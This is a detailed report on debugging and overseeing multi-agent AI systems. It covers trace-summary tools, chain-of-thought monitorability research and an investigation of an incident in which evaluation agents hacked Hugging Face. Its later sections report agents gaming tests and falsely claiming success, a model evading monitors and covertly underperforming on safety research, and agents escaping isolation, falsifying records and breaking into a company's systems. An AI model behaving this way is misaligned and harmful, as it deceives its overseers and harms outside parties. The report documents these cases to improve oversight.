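| Tool call | Delay, missing tool, timeout, malformed result |
| Model call | Delay, rate limit, timeout, network error, malformed response |

The shop could discard the records agent's message in step 4 and see whether the coordinator asks again or makes up an amount. It couldn't reproduce the actual mistake with these faults, because none replaces a correct figure with a plausible wrong one. Developers can add new faults, and one that does this would be worth adding.

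So far, the researchers have validated the tool only with delays of one second. They ran each of 30 programming tasks five times per condition, on a simple two-agent demonstration and on ChatDev, a system in which several agents develop software together. They divided the extra running time by the length of the delay, so a value of 1 means a one-second delay made the run one second longer.

| System | Delayed operation | Mean | Median |
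|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | First model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demonstration | Message between agents | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | First model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | Message between agents | 59.2 | 6.6 |

The ChatDev results don't establish Seyedghorban and colleagues' conclusion that small delays can grow dramatically as they pass through a complex system. A one-second pause doesn't change the text that the next agent reads, so it's unclear why it would add nearly a minute of work. The means are also far above the medians, which suggests that a few very slow runs account for much of the increase. ChatDev's agents may write more in some runs than in others, with or without a delay. The study doesn't report how much the running time varied between normal runs, so readers can't separate the delay's effect from ordinary variation.

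The tool doesn't yet compare traces automatically. A developer has to read the normal and faulty runs side by side and decide which differences come from the fault.

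## Shortened traces for human readers

A developer who debugs a run by hand has to read its trace, but few people read a long trace in full. They usually start with the agent's own report of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such reports with the logged tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions. A report referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, counting only the types of action, not their details.

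A good report leaves out most routine steps, so these low figures aren't a fault in themselves. But they were just as low in sessions that later needed human correction, so readers can't tell from a report's lack of detail that a session went wrong. The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report reflected that plan.

In the refund run, the coordinator could truthfully report that the refund went through. Whether a reader notices the overpayment depends on which details the summary keeps:

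| Summary | Does it reveal the overpayment? |
|---|---|
| "Refund issued successfully." | No |
| "Refunded $480 to the customer." | Only to someone who knows what the lamp cost |
| "Refunded $480 for a lamp. `lookup_order` gave $48 for the lamp and $480 for the whole order." | Yes |

### DiLLS and its three layers

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems. All eight found it hard work to get an overview of a run from its log. Some took notes to reconstruct the agents' plan, and one checked by hand whether the agents had done what they planned, because the log didn't record that.

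The researchers then built DiLLS, which presents a run in three layers. They adapted the layers from Activity Theory, a framework that divides human activities into goals, actions and routine operations.

| Layer | What it shows | What it might show for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan, its actions and their status, the agents involved, and the reasons for any change of plan | Read the policy, find the amount, pay, tell the customer: all completed |
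| Action | The operations within an action, with a short result for each | The records agent looked up the order and reported the amount |
| Operation | The detailed log | `lookup_order` returned 48 and 480 |

In DiLLS, a reader starts with a table of plans. A warning icon between two plans marks where the agents got stuck, and hovering over it shows their explanation. Other icons show whether each operation made progress. DiLLS groups neighbouring operations and summarises each group. Clicking a group opens its list of operations, and clicking an operation opens its log. The reader can also filter by agent or keyword to bring together related steps that are far apart in the run.

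Much of the text in the upper two layers is new, because DiLLS prompts the agents to report on their plans and progress, and a model later summarises the operations. These reports and summaries can be wrong. In one run, the agents counted an operation as progress although they had only found the same article again that they had found under their previous plan. This assessment made a participant in the user study suspicious, and after opening the details she concluded that the agents weren't taking their earlier work into account.

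### What the DiLLS study measured

Twelve developers each diagnosed two failed runs of Magentic-One, one with DiLLS and one with a plain log in time order, and had 20 minutes per run. The study used four runs, and three developers examined each run with DiLLS while three others used the plain log.

| | Plain log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
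| Share of failures that all three readers reported | 20% | 58% |
| Share of failures that only one reader reported | 50% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with poor plans and skipped actions, which a reader can find only by comparing what the agents planned with what they did.

The study had no answer key, so some of the additional failures may be wrong diagnoses. Sheng and colleagues asked participants for evidence of each failure, but nobody tested the diagnoses by repairing the system and rerunning it. The three readers may have agreed more often because they were right, or because DiLLS had marked the same actions as failed for all of them.

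*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested another trace display, VibeTrace, by asking twenty people multiple-choice questions about ten traces from real coding sessions, including where an error occurred and what caused it. The results favoured VibeTrace over the coding agent's ordinary terminal output for effectiveness and efficiency. This supports the general claim that a better layout helps people find faults, but it isn't evidence for the specific layers in DiLLS.

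Participants in the DiLLS study also knew that every run had produced a wrong answer. A shop employee who opens the refund run has no such warning and, because every action is marked as completed, has little reason to click down to the 48.

### Readers who don't know whether the run failed

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this harder situation with Magentic-UI, an agent system that browses the web for its user. They ran three studies with 12 participants each.

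In the first, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. As with the lamp, participants needed to know where a number came from.

In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct, using three kinds of summary that the researchers had prepared by hand:

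| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But the participants' explanations also point to a problem with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The agent in the refund run also followed a reasonable process: it looked up the policy, looked up the order, and paid.

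The third study tested a new interface based on the checklist. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than users of the original interface. These estimates are imprecise because the study had 12 participants, but they are a good reason not to treat the higher confidence in the DiLLS study as evidence of better diagnoses.

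### VCC selects recorded text

Zhang and Agrawala (2026), in *View-oriented Conversation Compiler for Agent Trace Analysis*, shorten traces without asking a model to rewrite them. Their program, VCC, processes a coding agent's log in four steps:

1. It splits the log into records and discards types that it treats as having no conversational content.
2. It labels each remaining piece as, for example, a user message, a tool call or a tool result.
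3. It numbers every line once.
4. It produces three views that share those line numbers.

The full view contains all the remaining text. The user-interface view shows the conversation as the user saw it, with each tool call reduced to one line and a pointer to the full version. The adaptive view shows only lines that match a search, with their labels and pointers.

If VCC could read the shop's logs, the user-interface view would hide the lamp's price because it leaves out tool results. A search for "480" in the adaptive view would work better, since it would list the order lookup, the agents' messages and the payment, and the reader could trace 480 back to its source. The 48 would appear only if it was on a matching line or the reader opened the full result.

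The full view, which Zhang and Agrawala call lossless, keeps everything that survives VCC's first two steps. Those steps drop API errors, progress records, some internal tool calls, and instructions that the surrounding software inserted into the conversation. Someone investigating why an agent stalled, or why it followed an instruction the user never wrote, may need those records, so a company should keep the original log as well.

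The evaluation used a language model as the reader, not people. The model read traces from 90 practice tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, and wrote lessons into a memory file. An agent then used the file on new tasks. The table compares raw logs with VCC's views, and each pair of figures gives the raw log first:

| Agent | Tokens per trace analysed | Normal tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
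|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 124,000 → 43,000 | 92.9% → 94.0% | 84.7% → 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 115,000 → 49,000 | 90.5% → 92.9% | 71.0% → 74.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 131,000 → 71,000 | 71.4% → 75.6% | 53.5% → 54.7% |

The token savings are large, but the improvements in completed tasks are small and come from a single run of each test. With Opus, the agent completed two more of the 168 normal tasks. Raw logs did better in a few categories, such as medium-difficulty normal tasks with Haiku. The experiment didn't include the adaptive view, and it measured whether the lessons helped later without checking whether the reader had found the faults.

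### Watson infers text that nobody recorded

If an agent never wrote down its reasons, no selection from the trace will contain them. Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Watson*, try to reconstruct the missing reasoning after the run:

1. A second copy of the agent's model receives the original input and output and writes reasoning that could connect them. If the model can't fill in text between a given beginning and end, Watson has it solve the task again step by step and keeps only attempts that reach the same output.
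2. Watson hides parts of the input one at a time and measures how much the probabilities of the original output change. This shows which parts influenced the agent most.
3. A model judge rejects explanations that emphasise parts with little influence.
4. Once Watson has enough explanations, at least ten in the researchers' tests, another model summarises what they have in common.

For the refund, Watson could take the records agent's input, which includes both prices, and its report of 480. It might explain that the agent took "the amount" to mean the amount the customer had paid. That is plausible, but the agent could also have misread the tool result. Even ten matching explanations would be weak evidence, because the same model generated them all and was given the answer it had to explain. The hiding step is more informative, because if removing the words "the amount" made 480 much less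 likely, the shop would have evidence that the request's wording mattered.

Rombaut and colleagues first tried Watson on two failures of AutoCodeRover, an agent that repairs software. In one, the reconstructed reasoning focused on test files, although the bug was elsewhere. A developer added a hint that the fix wasn't in the test files, and the agent then found the right file. But the agent's original output had already named the wrong file, so the developer might have written the same hint without Watson.

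The researchers also automated the procedure and compared hints based on Watson's reasoning with hints based only on the agent's answer. AutoCodeRover found the right location in 75 of 103 cases with Watson and 71 without it. OpenHands, a second coding agent, found it in 34 of 57 cases with Watson and 33 without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Another test compared Watson's text with the chain of thought that a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote. Both runs gave the same answer in 307 cases, and a model judge found the reasoning equivalent in 212 of them. Written reasoning may misrepresent how a model reached its answer, so this comparison can't establish that Watson's text is accurate. Rombaut and colleagues describe Watson's output as a representative sample of possible reasoning, not an exhaustive account.

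A display that mixes recorded and inferred text should label each kind, because readers need to check them differently:

| Text | Origin | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A line in VCC | Copied from the log, with some reformatting | Compare it with the original line |
| An operation summary in DiLLS | A model's rewording of the log | Read the operation's log |
| A progress icon in DiLLS | The agents' own judgement | Read the operations and judge again |
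| An explanation from Watson | A model's inference | Test it by changing the input and rerunning the model |

### Why a summary can lose information and still help

Let *F* be a fact about a run that someone wants to know, *T* the trace, and *S* a summary made only from that trace. Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another, in bits, and writes this as *I*. The data processing inequality then states:

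*I(F; S) ≤ I(F; T)*

A summary can't contain more information about the run than the trace does. Suppose 1 refund in 100 is wrong. Learning whether a given refund is wrong then provides about 0.08 bits of information on average. A trace with full contents provides all of this to a reader who can work through it. The summary "Refund issued successfully" provides none, because it would be the same for all 100 refunds. If the errors are overpayments, a summary with the amounts and their sources provides the full 0.08 bits in one or two sentences, but it provides nothing about a different question, such as whether the money went to the right customer.

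A reader with unlimited time therefore never gains by replacing the trace with a summary, and loses whenever the summary omits something relevant. But real readers have limits. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted coded messages, which contain a great deal of information about an opponent's plans but are useless to someone who can't decrypt them. Decryption makes the information usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't contradict the inequality, because processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use.

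An example with invented figures shows how much a reader's time matters. Suppose 1 run in 10 is faulty. A reviewer can read a full trace in ten minutes and recognise 90% of faults, or read a summary in one minute and recognise 60%.

| | Runs read in an hour | Faulty runs among them | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 6 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Summaries | 60 | 6 | 3.6 |

Summaries are much better for searching through many runs. For a single refund that a customer disputes, the full trace is better, because the reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising the fault, compared with 60% from a summary. If the summaries leave out amounts, the reviewer can't find an overpayment by reading them.

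### Linking each line to the raw record

One possible solution is to keep the whole trace and link each line of the summary to the records behind it. In their survey of agent logging, Wang and colleagues conclude that claims drawn from logs require supporting evidence, and links would help readers find it. VCC's pointers already do this for tool calls, and DiLLS lets readers click through to the log.

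Text traces are manageable to store. OpenAI's small three-agent example processed about 250,000 tokens, or roughly a megabyte, so a million such runs would need about a terabyte. Screenshots would need far more. The shop would also have to keep each trace for as long as anyone might rely on its summary. If sampling has discarded the trace, or the shop never opted in to recording content, the summary's link won't lead to anything useful.

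Privacy is harder to handle. The shop can restrict access to the full trace, but then some readers of the summary won't be able to open the links. If the shop deletes a customer's data, the summary may remain without its evidence. Copying the two prices and the tool's name into the summary would help, since they reveal little about the customer, so more staff could safely see them.

The biggest problem is that many readers don't follow links. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could always open the original trace, but they consulted it only 14 times in about 105 reviews, and only twice with the linked text. Some didn't view all the screenshots, and some thought they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. A few said they accepted a wrong answer partly because it had supporting evidence.

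Even a reader who follows every link may miss an omission. The link from "Refund issued successfully" would lead to the payment tool's "success" response, which confirms the statement but would not direct the reader to the lamp's price.

A language model could follow the links instead, but it may be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model check claims in agents' reports against the logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims they found unsupported. They drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

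For the refund, it would be safer to include the refund amount and the prices in the summary itself. A simple program could copy them from the tool calls without a model. The summary could instead list the agents' assumptions, which many participants in the second Magentic-UI study valued and some used to find errors. An entry such as "Assumed that 'the amount' means the order total" would immediately reveal the shop's mistake. But the researchers in that study wrote the assumptions by hand, and an automatic version would have to recognise that the records agent had made one. Copying the prices avoids this problem, but the shop would have to decide beforehand that prices matter, as it would when writing the price rule.

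## OpenAI's tests of written reasoning as evidence

The refund trace shows that the records agent received 48 and 480 and reported 480, but not why it chose the larger figure. If the agent's model reasons in writing before it answers, its chain of thought might include "The customer paid 480, so that is the amount." An investigator could read this in seconds and would know to reword the coordinator's request. A tool call shows only what an agent did, but the chain of thought may explain why in ordinary language. That makes it the most readable part of a trace, which is why OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents reads it.

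OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning favours written reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer. If the score depends only on the answer, training puts no direct pressure on the model to leave anything out of its reasoning.

But the text may still omit or misstate what drove an action, because a model calculates each word from its activations (the numbers that pass through its network) and may not write down everything that affects its answer. The records agent might report 480 without mentioning the choice, or give a plausible reason that didn't influence it.

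*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, separates two properties of written reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It is monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict something specific about the agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. A follow-up, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), gives the example of an agent that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning isn't completely faithful, but anyone who knows the times tables can follow it. The researchers test monitorability because faithfulness is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to measure.

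### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the agent really did or what influenced it. Guan and colleagues used three kinds of test to establish this:

| Test | How the researchers know | Example | What the monitor should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing in the prompt and see whether the agent's behaviour changes | A multiple-choice question, with and without a hint that a Stanford professor chose D | Signs that the hint influenced the answer |
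| Process | The problem has only a few known solutions, so a correct answer must have used one of them | Find a muon's speed from its lifetime and the distance it travels, which requires one of three approaches from relativity | One of those approaches |
| Outcome-property | The result reveals what the agent did | A coding task that no honest program can complete, so the agent must have cheated if the tests pass | Signs of cheating |

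In one run of an impossible coding task, the agent considered tampering with the clock and wrote that this was arguably cheating. In another, it rigged the tests without mentioning anything improper and told the user that it had implemented the fix. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could flag the first run but would find little evidence of cheating in the second.

### The score and its limits

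The study needed a score that allows comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates. Guan and colleagues chose:

*g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate*

The true-positive rate is recall, and the true-negative rate is 1 minus the false-positive rate. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A coin toss scores 0.25, and a monitor that flags everything scores 0. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how common faults are, so it is good for comparing models, but it doesn't show how many false alarms staff would have to read.

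Intervention tests need an adjustment because an agent that answers D after the hint might have chosen D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 71% of the D answers (0.60 ÷ 0.85). The true share may be higher. If the agent follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint determines 94% of the D answers (0.80 ÷ 0.85). Since the researchers can't observe the true share, they give a perfect recall score to any monitor that flags at least 71% of the D answers. In this example, a monitor could get that score while missing a quarter of the answers the hint determined.

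Process tests measure only recall, because the researchers have no sound way to count false alarms. An agent that gives a wrong answer may have used the right method and made an arithmetic error.

### Reasoning compared with actions

OpenAI tested the main monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, on three versions of each run: only the chain of thought, only the actions (tool calls, their results and the final answer), or everything. It did much better with only the chain of thought than with only the actions, and generally best with everything. Extra text doesn't always help, though. While training its most advanced models, OpenAI found a few cases where the monitor was fooled by the agent's final response, which seemed designed to fool the model that scored the answers.

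Monitors had high recall on most of the outcome-property tests. The exception was a set of tasks that agents couldn't complete because a tool or some information was missing. Some agents falsely claimed to have finished, and a lie that simple probably requires no written reasoning. The records agent's mistake is similarly simple, since it only had to copy one number instead of another. Monitors also did very poorly at detecting when a model had changed its judgement of a personal dispute to please the user.

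*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that monitoring can fail even when a model can't reach its answer without writing out its reasoning. A chain of thought can contain reasoning that the model needs and still not reveal a key factor behind the answer.

### Reasoning length, training and model size

Monitors generally did better when agents wrote more reasoning. Developers can often influence how much an agent writes, because many models have a setting for reasoning effort. The study also found that developers can often replace a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort, and get similar ability and reasoning that is easier to monitor. The smaller model may be slightly less capable and needs more computation to write the extra text, a tradeoff that OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The evidence comes from a family of models whose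 training computation varied by a factor of 100. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well.

Reinforcement learning didn't clearly reduce monitorability. In two large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the average monitorability score rose early and then stayed fairly level, apart from a dip midway through the second run. The score mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning.

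One apparent decline in the o3 run turned out to be a measurement error. In a test for deliberate underperformance, the model had almost stopped underperforming, and the score reflected random variation. Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the samples to decide whether an intervention had an effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. With this correction, the later part of the run has too few valid cases to report.

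The researchers also tried to damage monitorability by rewarding a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, and its monitorability score fell sharply. At first the model mainly wrote less. Later, some of its reasoning consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel". Another model, trained not to mention three specific topics, got a lower score on only one of the 13 evaluations. A narrow change in what a model writes could therefore go unnoticed in the average score.

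Questioning a model about its actions afterwards can recover some missing information. In preliminary results, when researchers asked models something like "Did you do something sketchy?", the reasoning behind the reply was more useful to monitors than the reply itself. The shop could question its records agent in the same way if it had saved the agent's full context.

### Accidental grading during training

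OpenAI has a policy against scoring the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, because a model could learn to omit incriminating thoughts while continuing to misbehave. In 2026, a new automated check showed that the company had accidentally broken this policy. The models that graded answers could also see the reasoning during some of the training of released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI used as a monitor in March.

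OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability. Access to the reasoning didn't measurably change the graders' scores, and the monitorability score stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with this analysis. Its author estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

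The remaining concern is that the training may have suppressed rare statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while keeping it, and OpenAI's two measurements might not change. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed such statements at perhaps 3%. It also notes that some of OpenAI's reassurances depend on unpublished evidence.

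Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models. Preventing such accidents may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. Redwood Research points out that scoring only the answers can also change the reasoning, and that a new model can pick up uninformative reasoning from older models whose output it trains on.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

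In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading models had little control over their written reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning would have difficulty hiding a plan there.

By September, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, so the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

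Shorter reasoning doesn't fully explain the decline. The system card, as The Stack quotes it, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI stresses that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But if the monitor relied partly on Astra's written reasoning, some of that reduction could come from less revealing reasoning instead of better behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes another measure with the same weakness, which tracks how often the model reasons about how a grader or monitor will judge it. OpenAI revised the card to emphasise that this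 measure counts only what the model writes down.

Astra's written reasoning has also revealed too little even without an instruction to hide anything. When Astra worked on safety research, OpenAI researchers noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag misalignment. OpenAI's follow-up test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, compared results on otherwise matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria when the prompt described the work as safety research and about 16% when it described the work as improving capabilities. Marcus Williams, one of OpenAI's researchers, said there was no evidence that this was strategic. He suggested that the model might find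 the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse openly.

Later models may be harder still to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studied two indirect measures: how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how well they control the reasoning they write. Models that are better at predicting text before reinforcement learning also reason better without writing, as do models with certain designs. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can increase control. OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, but it calls both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia notes that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

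Fortune (2026) reported on one of the design changes, Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so can do more computation without writing anything. The safety experts it quoted worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

### Reasoning as one layer of evidence

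*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring models' reasoning alongside other safety methods, because monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may become less informative as developers change their models. OpenAI takes the same position and says that Astra's results underscore the need for ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

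This is a good answer as long as the other layers can catch what the reasoning omits. The price rule can flag a $480 refund for a $48 lamp without the records agent's reasoning. For behaviour that no rule covers, the study's weaker results with actions alone suggest that problems would be harder to catch without informative reasoning. Monitoring reasoning and actions together still has some value with newer models. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests, but monitors that also see its actions can still catch particular sabotage attempts.

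A suspicious chain of thought is a good reason to investigate a run, but one that looks innocent is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. If the records agent's reasoning includes an explanation for choosing 480, the shop can test that explanation by changing the request and rerunning the task.

### What outside developers receive

OpenAI can read its own models' full reasoning, but developers who use a model through a provider's API may not be able to. According to Guan and colleagues, as of December 2025 developers could read the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek R1 model, but only a summary for the Claude 4 series and Gemini 2.5 and 3. An upgrade can reduce what a trace contains, as it did when Anthropic moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4, so developers need to check access again for each new model version.

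In a system with models from several providers, the gaps will be uneven. Suppose the shop had chosen these models:

| Agent | Model | Reasoning in the shop's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Claude 4 series | Summary |
| Records agent | Kimi K2 Thinking | Full text |
| Payments agent | A model without written reasoning | None |

The shop would be lucky here, because it would have the full reasoning of the agent that made the mistake. If the coordinator and the records agent swapped models, the shop might have only a summary such as "Looked up the order and reported the amount", which omits the choice between the two figures.

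Uneven access also makes it risky to compare agents. A monitor might raise most of its alarms about the records agent only because it can read more of that agent's reasoning. The shop should record whether each agent's trace contains full reasoning, a summary or nothing, and base comparisons on messages and tool calls, which it can capture for all three.

A provider may monitor full reasoning on its own side, as OpenAI does for customers' Astra agents, but it would see only its own models' reasoning. If a system uses models from several providers, there may be no one who can read all the agents' reasoning. The OpenAI tests also don't show how well one company's monitor can read the reasoning of another company's models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning of the models tested, but all the monitors came from OpenAI and may have been better at interpreting the style of OpenAI's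 models.

### Activations as a fuller record

A model's activations include the intermediate results that it never puts into words. Take a model with 80 layers that produces 8,192 values per layer for each token, at 2 bytes per value:

*80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token*

The activations from a run of 100,000 tokens would take up about 131 GB, more than 300,000 times as much space as the run's text, which would need about 0.4 MB. A million runs the size of OpenAI's small three-agent example would need about 330 petabytes for activations. These estimates count only one set of values per layer, and a model also calculates others.

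Storing all the activations is usually unnecessary, because anyone who keeps the model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training) and the full text of a run can recalculate the activations, apart from small rounding differences. The shop could do this for a model it runs on its own computers. For a model behind an API, it has no access to the weights and may not have the full text.

A person can't read the activations directly, since the example model produces 655,360 numbers for every token. Probes, small programs trained to recognise patterns in these numbers, can extract some of their meaning. OpenAI's monitoring system uses probes to flag possible trouble. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, describes a method by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt that produces readable statements instead:

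1. Probes examine the activations at each word and classify it as, for example, a name, a country or an occupation.
2. An algorithm finds the part of the activations that indicates which words belong together.
3. A lookup procedure combines the results into statements such as `WorksAs(Greg, nurse)`.

The researchers trained the probes only on simple English templates, but the method also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored it with the Jaccard index, the number of correct statements found divided by the number of distinct statements across the extracted and correct lists. If a text contains four facts and the method extracts three of them plus one false statement, the index is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6. The method's score was within 10% of the score from prompting the model for the facts.

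The method was most useful when the model's output was unreliable. The researchers tested it on prompts containing malicious instructions, on a model with a hidden trigger, and on questions where gender bias distorted the answers. In all three settings, the extracted statements were more faithful to the input than the model's answers were.

The method finds only the kinds of fact its probes can recognise. To use it on the refund, somebody would need access to the records agent's weights and would have to train probes for items and amounts. If the probes extracted `Price(lamp, 48)` and `Total(order, 480)`, that would suggest the agent's model had read the tool result correctly, and the shop would have more reason to suspect the wording of the coordinator's request.

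## Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them began using a server that supplied their software packages to exchange messages and look for ways to cheat. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored its tasks. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

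Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish what the agents had done and why. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and focused on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from their report. They took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free in the analysis.

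### Transcripts and board entries

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and full chain of thought. They also had a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries.

Most of those entries were pieces of files rather than messages. An entry could hold only a short text, so agents split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. About 1.05 million entries were pieces of 5,855 files, an average of 179 per file, and roughly 63,000 were ordinary messages. Most of the remainder were probably file pieces that the sorting rules had missed. Altogether, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators decoded 4,489 of the files but opened far fewer.

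OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so it had to choose which transcripts to hand over. It assembled the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain. A search like this mostly finds agents whose behaviour the searcher already knows about. The investigators searched this set for the writers of 15 board messages about the attack and could match only three of the messages to a writer. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and found the writers of a quarter of them.

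For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler text-pattern search. It selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which were already in the first set.

The investigators learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified some of their tool-call records. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a joint project, was an agent's name.

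The new search was easy to describe and repeat, but it would have missed any agent that attacked Hugging Face without using this board.

### Joining messages to the agents that wrote and read them

In a planned multi-agent system, a shared trace ID can link one agent's request to the work that follows. OpenAI hadn't meant these agents to communicate, so the investigators had to link them through the text of their messages, which they did in both directions.

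They drew 100 random messages from the board and had a model search every transcript for the action that produced each one. The model found the action for 93 messages and a likely author for another six.

GPT-5.6 Sol went through each context window (the text a model can process at once) in the transcripts. For each one, it picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read and acted on, and summarised what was happening at the time. The investigators then matched the messages agents had read to the ones agents had written.

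Only the first method can reveal missing transcripts, because a message with no identifiable author suggests that its author's transcript is missing. The second method was practical for far more messages. It produced about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, more than the board contained. Some were duplicates, and many were probably failed attempts to post, which appear in an agent's transcript but not on the board.

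The messages were hard to understand without this context because they were terse and full of abbreviations. Sender names were also unreliable because any agent could post under any name. One agent admitted accidentally posting as another, and by the end of 13 July, 19 agents had published keys for signing their messages. Tracing messages to transcripts made the investigators more confident that each name usually belonged to a single agent.

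The joined records also showed who was directing whom. One agent, which the report calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that led back to PHASEONE[big]. The board alone would not show whether anyone carried out an assignment, and a single agent's transcript would not necessarily show where the assignment began.

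OpenAI matched the tasks discussed on the board with its test results. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of all 898 tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed. This supports the investigators' view that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

### What was missing

The investigators estimated how much they hadn't seen:

| Missing material | Estimated size | Basis |
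|---|---|---|
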